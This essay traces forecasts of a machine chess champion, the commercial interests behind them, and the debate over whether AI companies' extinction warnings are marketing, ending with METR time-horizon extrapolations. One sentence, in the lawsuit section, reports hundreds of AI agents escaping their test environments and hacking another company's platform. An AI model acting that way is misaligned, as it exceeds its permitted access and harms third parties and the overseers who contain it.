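Asked in October 1989 what would happen if he lost to Deep Thought, Kasparov told Sports Illustrated that "No one would care about chess anymore" and that human chess would become second class (*It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0*, 1989). Marsland disagreed, telling the 1991 panel that people would come to accept defeat as they had when trains began to outpace runners, and that chess would survive as a pastime. Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster who had expected Kasparov to win easily, wrote in 1997 that people would keep playing chess and use computers as patient tutors, and that he himself would always want to beat his brother.

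Marsland and Seirawan were right, as chess clearly survived the machines' victory. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, writes that more people play chess than ever and that the human world championship attracts larger audiences, but gives no figures. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many people open an account and then stop using it. Machines did not necessarily make chess more popular, since much of the recent growth followed the pandemic and a popular television drama, *The Queen's Gambit*.

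World championship prize money, however, has fallen by roughly two-thirds after inflation, from $3 million for Kasparov and Karpov in 1990 to $2.5 million for Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju in 2024. Machines may not be the cause, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the world title had split in two before Deep Blue won. Still, the fall counts against the claim that chess has flourished in every way since 1997.

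Some people predicted that computers would solve chess, meaning they would prove the result with best play on both sides. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, replied that no conceivable technology could do this, given some 10^40 legal positions. Schaeffer solved checkers, a much smaller game, in 2007. Complete tables for chess cover only positions with up to seven pieces, and a game starts with 32. A computer could beat the champion without solving chess, because it only had to make fewer mistakes than the champion.

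Engines changed how people learn the game, as Seirawan had expected. Kasparov wrote that a child could now have a top-level opponent at home without a professional trainer, which helped countries with little chess tradition produce prodigies. He also wrote that players had become less attached to established principles and more willing to judge a move by whether it worked. He noted that Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991 and had been broken 20 times since. Engines cannot explain the start of that trend, because programs on home computers were still well below grandmaster strength in 1991. Kasparov partly credited databases of games, which let young players absorb patterns much faster.

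Stafford describes stronger evidence from Strittmatter and colleagues, who compared players' moves in 125 years of professional tournaments with the moves Stockfish rated best. The share of matching moves rose steadily and began to rise faster among players born after about 1980, who could train with strong programs while young. This timing is consistent with the programs having improved human play, although players who study with an engine will also tend to copy its choice of moves.

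Engines also made cheating much easier, which none of these forecasters mentioned. During the 2006 world championship match in Elista, Russia, Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik of getting computer help in his private bathroom, the only part of the venue without video surveillance. Topalov never proved it, and Kramnik won. Hoekenga notes that Topalov's accusation reversed the one from 1997, when Kasparov suspected a machine of getting help from a person. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and FIDE later banned him for six years.

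### People and computers on the same side

In 1997 both McCarthy and Kasparov suggested contests in which people would play with computers instead of against them. Kasparov tried this in León, Spain, in 1998, in a match against Topalov in which each player could consult a computer during play. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but the León match ended 3–3. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to prove that, but the explanation is plausible, since both players could check for tactical mistakes.

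A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess.com allowed any combination of people and machines. The computer Hydra, which beat Michael Adams that year, took part but was no match, according to Kasparov, for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters with better equipment. Kasparov thought they won because they were skilled at directing their programs to examine the right positions deeply.

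The result showed that people could still add something in 2005, when the best programs were only slightly stronger than the best people and made strategic mistakes that a good player could recognise. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 700 points between 2006 and 2023. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2%, so a person who overrules a modern engine is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A person can still prepare openings or choose what the engine should examine, but has very little room to improve on its moves.

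Campbell told Scientific American in 2017 that people and computers together were better than either alone, and that this was "definitely true" in chess. The best-known evidence for that claim at the time dated from 2005.

### Why the consequences were harder to predict

The typical expert in Edmonton in 1989 predicted a date for the machine's victory that was about three years too late. The belief that a champion program would explain human thought, or would also be able to write plays, was a worse mistake, because it was wrong about what winning at chess required. Kasparov's fear that people would lose interest in chess was also a worse prediction than most of the dates, since the game gained players.

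People forecasting when a machine would beat the world champion could use chess ratings. Each tournament gave them new evidence of how far the best machine was behind the champion, and they could revise their estimates. However, chess ratings predict only the results of chess games. A forecaster could extend Berliner's line of 45 points a year to Kasparov's level to estimate when a program would reach it, but not to find out whether that program would understand a novel or whether anyone would still pay to watch Kasparov play.

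There was better evidence about whether people would give up chess, because machines had already overtaken almost everyone who played it and those players had not lost interest. By 1990 machines sold in ordinary shops played at master level, so most players could buy one that would beat them. In 1987 a quarter of the players registered with the US Chess Federation refused to face computers in tournaments, according to Hoekenga, but they went on playing one another.

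## Commercial interests and the accuracy of forecasts

Some of the people who forecast a machine champion also sold chess computers, or depended on companies that lent them hardware. They had an incentive to make machines sound promising, and a sceptic might have discounted their predicted dates for that reason alone. Sellers did exaggerate how well their machines already played, but that does not mean they also exaggerated how soon a machine would beat the world champion.

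### The unbeatable CRC-102

The exaggeration began before any computer could play a full game of chess. In January 1952 the British Chess Magazine ran a news item, reprinted by Winter, about the CRC-102, a "portable" computer that weighed 500 pounds and cost $80,000. Richard Sprague, one of its designers at the Computer Research Corporation in California, claimed that it could play unbeatable chess. Donald Jacobs, whose own company had developed a 140-pound computer, offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat the CRC-102 over 20 games without his machine's help. The Computer Research Corporation declined, saying that the "urgency for this machine in the defence effort" made a match untimely.

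Jacobs was a competitor, so he had an interest in embarrassing the company. But he offered a test that would have cost him money if he was wrong. Sprague was talking about a machine that already existed, so a few games would have settled the matter.

### Advertised ratings

By the 1980s shops sold chess computers as consumer goods, and buyers could compare them by rating. International Players Chess News' *A History of Chess Computers* (1986) rates the four main makers' best machines at just under 1600 at the end of 1981. Most makers claimed ratings between 1700 and 1799. The history blames competition, because a maker that gave the true rating would have seemed to be selling the weakest machine on the market.

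Spacious Mind's *Fidelity Model SC9 Sensory Challenger 9 (1982) Electronic Chess Computer* reproduces text in which Fidelity advertised an "official" US rating of 1771 for a 1982 model. The magazine put the same machine at about 1600. Fidelity and the magazine could both have been honest, because a genuine rating might not apply to the model people bought. The US Chess Federation let makers enter any machine in ordinary tournaments but could not check that it matched the one in the shops, so many makers entered faster versions.

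The federation also had a stricter test using off-the-shelf machines. In late 1984 ten Novag Super Constellations played 40 games against people with an average rating of 1982. They scored 22 points, which gave the model a rating of 2018. Novag continued to claim a rating above 2200, but a machine that strong should have scored about 31 points, and bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. According to the magazine, most other makers avoided the test because they feared bad publicity.

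The magazine may not have been neutral either. Its article recommends the Super Constellation to serious players and lists prices for used and rebuilt machines, which suggests that the writers had some to sell. The Swedish rating list is a better check, because the association that ran it tested most models over hundreds of games and described itself as "totally free from commercial connections" (quoted in Pribut, 1995, *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ*).

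Pribut's guide advised readers to add 180 points to a Swedish rating to get its US equivalent. The Swedish association later lowered its whole list by about 100 points, so converting the ratings in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) means adding about 280 points. The last column below shows the converted ratings.

| Machine | Advertised US rating | Other US figure | Swedish rating, converted |
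|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity Sensory Challenger 9 (1982) | 1771 | about 1600, magazine | not listed |
| Novag Super Constellation (1984) | over 2200 | 2018, federation test | about 1920 |
| Fidelity Excellence (1985) | about 2000 | about 1800, magazine | about 1940 |
| Fidelity Mach II (1988) | 2120 | none | about 2100 |
| Fidelity Mach III | 2265 | 2265, federation test | about 2180 |
| Novag Sapphire (1990s) | 2383 | 2383, federation test in faster games | about 2270 |

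The Mach II figure comes from Spacious Mind's *Fidelity Model 6097 Excel 68000 Mach II C+ LA Version (1988)*, and the Swedish rating is for a closely related version. The Sapphire figure comes from a sales catalogue that Chess for All Ages (2015) reproduces. Machines do better in faster games, so the Sapphire's 2383 was not a fair guide to its strength in a slow tournament.

After conversion to the US scale, all five machines with a Swedish rating are below their advertised figure. The gap is about 280 points for the Super Constellation. For the others it is between 20 and 110, and the conversion could easily be wrong by that much. Pribut's guide says that Swedish ratings might be 50 to 250 points lower than US ones. Adding Hsu's 85 points instead of 180 would make every gap about 95 points wider. The Swedish testers also found the Excellence about as strong as the Super Constellation, although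 the magazine considered it some 200 points weaker. This disagreement is another reason not to rely on the magazine alone.

Official tests only narrowed the gap. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Mach III earned its 2265 rating in 48 games, and a rating based on so few games can be off by about 100 points. Chess Computer UK's *Fidelity Elite Premiere* still calls the program "Mach III 2265", but gives its Elo rating as 1983.

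Fidelity was also accused of cheating. Edwards (2005), in *Ethics, twenty years ago*, recalled a 1992 magazine article saying that Fidelity had entered 8 MHz machines in a 1985 rating event while selling an identical-looking model that ran at 3 MHz. This second-hand account, written 20 years after the event, is weak evidence, but Fidelity would have gained from such a switch. The Swedish list rates the Excellence at 1664 at 3 MHz and 1707 at 4 MHz. If the gain per doubling of speed stayed the same, running at 8 MHz would add about 150 points to the 3 MHz rating.

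Buyers could judge a chess computer's strength by playing it. Experienced owners of the Super Constellation guessed after a month that its rating was slightly below 2000, much closer to the official rating than to Novag's claim. Nobody could test a forecast about the world championship this way, because it might take decades to come true or fail.

### What the sponsors gained

The strongest programs needed computers that few universities could spare, so their programmers depended on manufacturers. The Northwestern program ran on Control Data's Cyber 176 in the late 1970s. Cray Research supplied Cray Blitz with time on a supercomputer in Minnesota, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Harry Nelson of the Cray Blitz team worked. Monroe Newborn recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006) that Data General lent him computers wherever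 his program, Ostrich, was playing.

Newborn usually arranged these loans through Data General's sales offices, which suggests that the company saw them partly as marketing. A chess tournament was a public demonstration of a computer's speed, but the demonstration could go wrong, as when Cray Blitz lost to Bebe and Hitech in 1985.

Sponsors and their programmers also had technical reasons. Nelson thought chess was a good example of what several processors could do together. Marcy Holle, an IBM public relations manager who sat in on Horgan's 1996 interview with the Deep Blue team, called chess "the perfect model" for understanding parallel processing and applying it elsewhere. Murray Campbell told Scientific American that IBM had hired the team to find out whether the best players had some ability that computers would lack for the foreseeable future. Holle and Campbell both worked for IBM,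 so their explanations are not independent evidence, but they are believable, since a company can want research and publicity from the same project.

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports IBM's own estimates of the free advertising it received, which were more than $250 million from the 1996 match and $500 million from the rematch. The rematch cost IBM about $5 million to stage, according to *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer* (Shenoy). If both figures are right, the publicity from the rematch was worth about a hundred times what IBM spent on staging it. But estimates like these usually value news coverage at the price of buying the same space, so they do not show whether the publicity increased sales. The $5 million also excludes the years of work on the machine.

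The evidence of a financial gain is much weaker. Schaeffer and Plaat note that IBM's shares rose by more than $4 after Deep Blue won the second game, and by more than $10 over the match, to a new high. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says that the good publicity added billions to IBM's value and that supercomputer sales "boomed". To show that the match caused the rise in the share price, someone would have to compare IBM's shares with the rest of the market and allow for other news about the company. Even IBM's own estimate of the publicity's value, half a billion dollars, is too small to explain a gain of billions. The claim about sales would need figures from before and after the match, preferably alongside those of IBM's competitors.

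IBM's *Deep Blue* says that the chess machine's technology helped supercomputers work on drug discovery, financial risk and genetics. This may be true, but IBM is describing its own achievement, and others were developing large parallel computers at the same time.

IBM estimated that the match it lost in 1996 produced half as much publicity as the one it won. The company therefore benefited from a close contest whether or not Deep Blue won, and had less need to promise a victory by a particular date. It also limited the resources it committed to winning. The team's manager, C.-J. Tan, told Horgan that IBM had a computer with four times as many processors in the same building, but using it for the match would have stopped all other research there.

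### Forecasters and their stakes

The table compares eight forecasts with the date of Deep Blue's match win. Errors in years can mislead, because the win was 40 years away when Simon and Newell made their forecast and only eight years away when Hsu made his. The last column therefore shows the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a lower score means the forecast was too early.

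| Forecaster | Stake | Error in years | Predicted wait ÷ actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | No chess product; leaders of AI research | −30 | 0.25 |
| Newborn, 1981 | Organised tournaments | −11 | 0.3 |
| The Spracklens, 1981 | Sold chess programs | −1 | 0.9 |
| Thompson, 1981 | Built Belle at Bell Laboratories | +9 to +14 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Berliner, 1982 | Worked at the university offering the Fredkin Prize | −7 | 0.5 |
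| Hyatt, 1982 | Ran his program on Cray computers | +5 | 1.3 |
| Hsu, 1989 | Built Deep Thought; about to join IBM | −3 | 0.6 |
| Levy, 1989 | Had run a chess software firm | +17 | 3.1 |

The two 1982 forecasts come from Kristof's newspaper article. Berliner guessed about 1990, and Hyatt thought a machine would probably win within 20 years.

Dan and Kathe Spracklen had the clearest commercial interest. In 1981, the year of their forecast, they joined Fidelity, the largest maker of chess computers, and International Players Chess News credits them with adding about 200 points to Fidelity's best machine within months. They had a slight incentive to predict an early date, because it would have made their field sound exciting. But the magazine observed that most customers already lost every game to the best machines and had no use for anything stronger, so those customers had little reason to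 care when a computer would beat the world champion.

The Spracklens' forecast of 15 years was almost exactly right. In 1982, however, their employer, Fidelity, advertised a rating of 1771 for a machine running their program, perhaps 170 points above its true strength. Buyers would have been wrong to judge the forecast by that advertising. A high rating helped Fidelity sell machines, while a forecast about the 1990s had little effect on sales.

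David Levy had an interest in both fast and slow progress. He wrote the program for a SciSys chess computer that won the commercial section of the 1981 microcomputer championship, and by about 1984 he headed the company Intelligent Software, according to *Chess on Chips*. Fast progress would have helped that business. But he had also made money and a reputation by betting against machines, which gave him a reason to expect slow progress. His 1989 forecast of 2014 was the latest date in the table and did nothing to promote chess software.

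Levy had made the opposite mistake ten years earlier. In the 1979 interview that Afflictor reprints, he said computers would almost inevitably become perhaps 100,000 or a million times faster within a decade. Deep Thought in 1989 was only four or five times as fast as Belle had been in 1980. His business can hardly explain both his excessive optimism in 1979 and his excessive pessimism in 1989.

The forecast by his business partner, Kevin O'Connell, looks more like advertising. O'Connell said that the company's own programs, which it hoped to sell, would soon beat Levy, and a customer who believed him had a reason to buy one.

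Feng-hsiung Hsu had an interest in forecasting an early date, because a builder who promises quick success is more likely to find money to continue. He answered the Edmonton survey a few months before IBM hired him. His team's 1990 article, written after the move, gave the even earlier date of 1992. The team offered 1992 only as a best case, so the earlier date need not reflect IBM's influence. Horgan later asked why the machine had not reached the rating projected in the article's graph. Campbell replied that many readers had misinterpreted the graph and that the team had qualified the projection carefully. Tan said that the project had taken longer than expected.

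Hsu may also have been optimistic before he had a stake in the outcome. Someone who expected a machine champion to take 25 years would be unlikely to spend several years designing chips for one. People who work on a project tend to be those who think it will succeed soon, whether or not money is involved.

Newborn had no chess product to sell, and neither did Simon and Newell, but their two forecasts were the most over-optimistic in the table. Newborn wanted attention for his tournaments, and Simon and Newell wanted it for AI research, so each had an interest in an early date. But if such ambitions count as a stake, almost everyone in the table had a similar one. Thompson wanted Belle to do well and Hyatt needed time on Cray's computers, yet both named dates that were too late. David Cahlander, who had worked on Control Data's Cyber 176, answered "never".

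Eight forecasts, chosen because someone happened to write them down, cannot show how much a financial interest affects accuracy. Only two of the forecasters in the table sold chess software. One predicted a date a year too early, and the other predicted a date 17 years too late. Even if selling software had no effect, two sellers' forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the right date about half the time. The table does not rule out a small bias towards early dates among sellers, but it does not support a large one, because the forecasts that were too early by the most came from people with no product to sell.

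A reader in 1981 would have gained very little by ignoring everyone with something to sell. The five dates from Los Angeles were 1986, 1991, 1996, about 2000 and 2006 or later. The middle date, 1996, was the best forecast, and it came from the Spracklens, who had a commercial interest. Without it, the median of the other four is halfway between 1991 and 2000, which is also about 1996.

The 1997 match gives a similar comparison over a much shorter time. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, but he scored two and a half. Campbell, who had spent years working on the machine at IBM, thought a drawn match most likely. His forecast was off by half a point, compared with at least a point and a half for the experts. Campbell told Scientific American this 20 years later, so he may have remembered his forecast as more accurate than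 it was. But he had helped improve the machine since 1996 and knew of progress that outsiders had not seen, so his job gave him relevant knowledge as well as a stake in the result.

### Who called the forecasts publicity

Hardly anyone at the time seems to have dismissed a predicted date as publicity. Critics directed that complaint at current products and events instead. International Players Chess News accused makers of boasting about the machines they were selling. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that IBM had used its "publicity juggernaut" to get all it could from the 1997 match, and that it had bought the right to play Kasparov instead of earning it. Shenoy quotes a Wall Street Journal headline that called Deep Blue an IBM "publicity coup". Kasparov objected that IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor.

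Levy acknowledged that his bet had brought publicity, and said in 1979 that it had probably made people want to write the program that would beat him. But he had bet that the machines would lose, so his case does not fit the usual suspicion that people seek attention by exaggerating what computers will do.

People who doubted the forecasts gave reasons to do with chess and computers, such as Mednis's appeal to intuition and Hyatt's trouble with passed pawns. Kasparov told his French interviewer in 1989 that a machine would always remain a tool to help a player work and prepare. Levy was doubtful because too many early dates had already passed without the predictions coming true. His reason was perhaps the most useful, since anyone could check how earlier forecasts had turned out without guessing at a forecaster's motives.

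Newborn recalled that at every stage some people had insisted the programs would never get any better, and he thought grandmasters who took this view were "defending their turf". He said this in 2005, when he already knew who had been right. Grandmasters did have something to lose, and both Mednis and Kasparov wrongly said "never". But Mikhail Botvinnik and Bobby Fischer, who were also professional players, took the machines seriously.

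Kasparov also had a commercial connection to chess computers. The catalogue in Chess for All Ages includes models called the Kasparov Travel Champion and the Kasparov President. A critic could have found a motive for almost anything he said about computers. His remark about tools would have worked in an advertisement for either model, and his claim that no machine would ever beat him suited his position as world champion.

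## The claim that today's AI forecasts are marketing

Critics now often dismiss AI companies' forecasts as marketing, but hardly anyone said this about the dates predicted for computer chess in the 1980s. The companies forecast systems far more capable than people, and some of their leaders warn that such systems could kill everyone. Critics argue that both the forecasts and the warnings bring in money.

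The dispute grew much louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His warning soon had 142 million views, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

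### The critics' case

Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. AI is enormously expensive, and investors will keep funding it only if they expect it to be extraordinarily powerful. Customers who hear that AI could end civilisation may also conclude that it is powerful enough to handle routine work such as office email.

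In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, from rogue systems to extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. Investors like to hear that a technology is the most important in history, and a company that presents itself as the responsible one stands out from its competitors.

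The timing is weak evidence, however. A funding round of that size usually takes longer than 17 days to arrange, so most of the investors had probably decided to invest before the essay came out. Anthropic also issues warnings so often that almost any funding round would come soon after one.

Other critics think the companies want political influence. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. The cigarette makers delayed regulation by calling for more research, whereas AI companies talk about many possible future risks. Emily Bender of the University of Washington called the companies' warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power" that distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting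 with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

Richard Seymour explained in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) why people who fear AI might still build it. They believe that if they stop, less careful people will build it instead. By this reasoning, greater danger strengthens the case for funding the careful company. Seymour called this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

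In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that a decade of warnings about AI had mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors responded to each one by putting in billions more. Investors could also judge the companies by their products and sales, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was due to the warnings.

These charges are general, but *Against credulous AI hype* also makes a more specific one that outsiders could partly check. It suggests that Anthropic may have published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. The model was apparently Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a real jump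 in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic may still have wanted the publicity, but part of what it claimed was true.

### What a motive can show

Serazio, Seymour and Marcus all accept that people inside the companies may believe their own warnings. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The strongest form of the charge is therefore that the companies profit from these warnings, which may still be sincere and true.

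A company's motive affects how strong its forecast is as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about future AI has a 20% chance of being true. If a company would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, hearing the company make it should raise the reader's estimate to about 27%. If the company would make the claim equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 20%. A motive can make the company's statement useless as evidence, but it can't make the claim less likely than the other evidence suggests.

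For years, most other technology companies played down the dangers of AI instead of warning about them, which suggests that they didn't see warnings as good advertising. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. In 2023 Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip maker Nvidia, said he had never worried about the technology. Nvidia profited more from the AI boom than almost any other company. Still, companies can sell similar products in different ways, and a reputation for caution may suit Anthropic better than it would suit Nvidia.

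In 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when OpenAI was far larger, he did not expect people to go extinct and thought the future would be great. OpenAI needed more money every year, so if warnings reliably attracted it, the company had little reason to tone them down. This weakens the objection a critic could raise, that Altman dropped the warnings once he no longer needed them to attract money.

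### People with nothing to sell

Some people made similar forecasts long before there were AI companies to invest in. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, stayed out of the big technology companies and in 2023 became one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction.

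People with no stake at all are harder to find. Marcus points out that campaigners against AI risk have written bestsellers and raised perhaps a billion dollars. That gives them a reason to sound alarmed, but not to help OpenAI sell shares. People who leave a company may also keep a financial interest in it. The New Republic notes that OpenAI recently let current and former employees sell up to $30 million of shares each. More than 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each.

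### What the warnings cost

Gioino (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines learned it was worse to voice a fear about their own product than to say nothing. AI companies may be learning this too. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) described a consumer backlash in April and suggested that the companies might regret their messages once they had shares to sell. After Coxon's posts, many members of Congress called for new regulation.

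Anthropic's warnings do not seem to have put investors off. When the company went public on 19 November 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares, and the price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. This fits the critics' view that warnings do not hurt a company's fundraising, but it does not show that warnings help, because investors could have bought the shares for the company's products despite its warnings.

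The clearest cost so far is in court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing or releasing new models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups use the companies' own statements as evidence:

- Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.
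- Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".
- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction".
- Google DeepMind researchers wrote that AI matching human intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that permanently destroy humanity.
- Zuckerberg has acknowledged concerns about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence.

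The advocacy groups suing the AI companies write of the companies' claims about the danger, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They therefore reject the idea that the warnings are only marketing, and they need the court to take the warnings seriously. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) explains that the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating the danger. A company's past warnings help to show what it knew. If a company answered that it had exaggerated, it would be admitting that its critics were right to call the warnings marketing.

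Besides executives' statements, the groups cite incidents such as one in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environments and hacked another company's platform. The suit may still fail, because lawyers doubt that anyone can sue to prevent such a disaster, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. The suit also doesn't prove that the companies expected their warnings to hurt them; Altman's remark was 11 years old when the groups quoted it.

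One statement in the complaint is especially poor evidence of marketing. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic had a legal reason to include this whether or not it helped sell shares.

Companies can also be sued for acting on the warnings. In September 2026, another lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, 2026).

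### Chess as a precedent

Defenders of a company's forecast can cite the Spracklens, who sold chess programs and still predicted the date of a machine champion almost exactly. Their example shows that forecasters with a financial interest can be right. But it is little evidence of how often they are right, and chess was unusually easy to forecast.

The rules of chess stayed the same throughout the period. Players and programs had ratings on roughly the same scale, because they could play each other. Beating the world champion was also a clear endpoint, although people still argue over whether the 1997 match or the 2006 match settled it. Forecasts about AI in general lack these advantages. "Human-level" AI could mean a program that passes exams, one that does most office jobs or one that does everything a person can do, and these could arrive years apart.

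*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* also questions whether success in one field is evidence for another. Chess and Go, which AI researchers often cite to argue that computing power beats expert knowledge, are narrow games with a clear winner, whereas a team working on car loans struggled even to define what its program should predict. The essay notes that AI researchers have proved sceptics wrong so often that they tend to dismiss new criticism as uninformed.

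As a reader of the essay objected, language has no fixed rules or winner either, yet language models have improved enormously. But the lack of clear rules does make progress harder to measure and a predicted date harder to check.

Chess is also a selected example. People remember it because a machine did become champion, so a fair test of AI forecasts has to include the ones that failed.

### Forecasts that failed

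In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources and found that over-optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The table gives some examples.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Latest year allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1989 |
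| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | An explosion in science, led by machines, in about 1978 | 1978, a single guess |
| Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | about 1997 |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far beyond any person's intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 |

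All five forecasts were wrong. Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date by 16 years, so the predicted wait was eight years longer in 1970 than in 1962.

In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years. More than half therefore expected this by 2022, and no computer had reached that level by then. But the most common answer was more than 50 years, so the experts were not all wildly optimistic.

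Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated the early hype. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained obvious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". It is fairer to criticize Simon's 1960 forecast, but writers who quote it usually leave out that he expected people to keep an advantage in work such as dealing with others face to face.

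Commercial interest does not explain these failures well. Most of the forecasters worked in universities, although they depended on research grants. In AI generally, as in chess, some of the worst forecasts came from people with no product to sell. When businesses began to invest heavily in AI in the early 1980s, the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow job. One of them was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

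Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, because earlier failures had made them cautious. These findings do not support the conclusion some people draw from this history, that experts always predict human-level AI in about 20 years and are always wrong. The best-known collection of forecasts is also narrow, since about 70% of them come from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s or a single set of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

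An earlier review, *How We're Predicting AI* by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), reported that the dates experts predicted looked no different from other people's. AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The finding therefore doesn't justify ignoring experts, though their failed predictions still call for caution.

### A counterpart to the Elo rating

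The early forecasters had almost nothing to measure. The closest thing to an Elo rating for AI today is probably the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

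Elo ratings have a similar basis to a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time. A chess player is expected to score 50% against an opponent with the same rating.

The longest AI time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in those 20 months takes about 4¾ doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is fairly close to METR's estimate.

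A forecaster can extend this trend as David Levy extended the ratings of chess programs in 1986. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. The table also shows the dates for a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate for the years from 2019.

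| Time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 2,000 hours | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |

These dates have the same weakness as the trend lines in chess, since nobody knows whether the rate will hold. Recently, forecasters have been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written early in 2026 by a researcher at METR, put the longest time horizon at about five hours and projected somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year if the past trend continued. The researcher's forecasts for software, made only a month earlier, already looked much too conservative. By November the best public models had passed 20 hours, but METR was using new and harder tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

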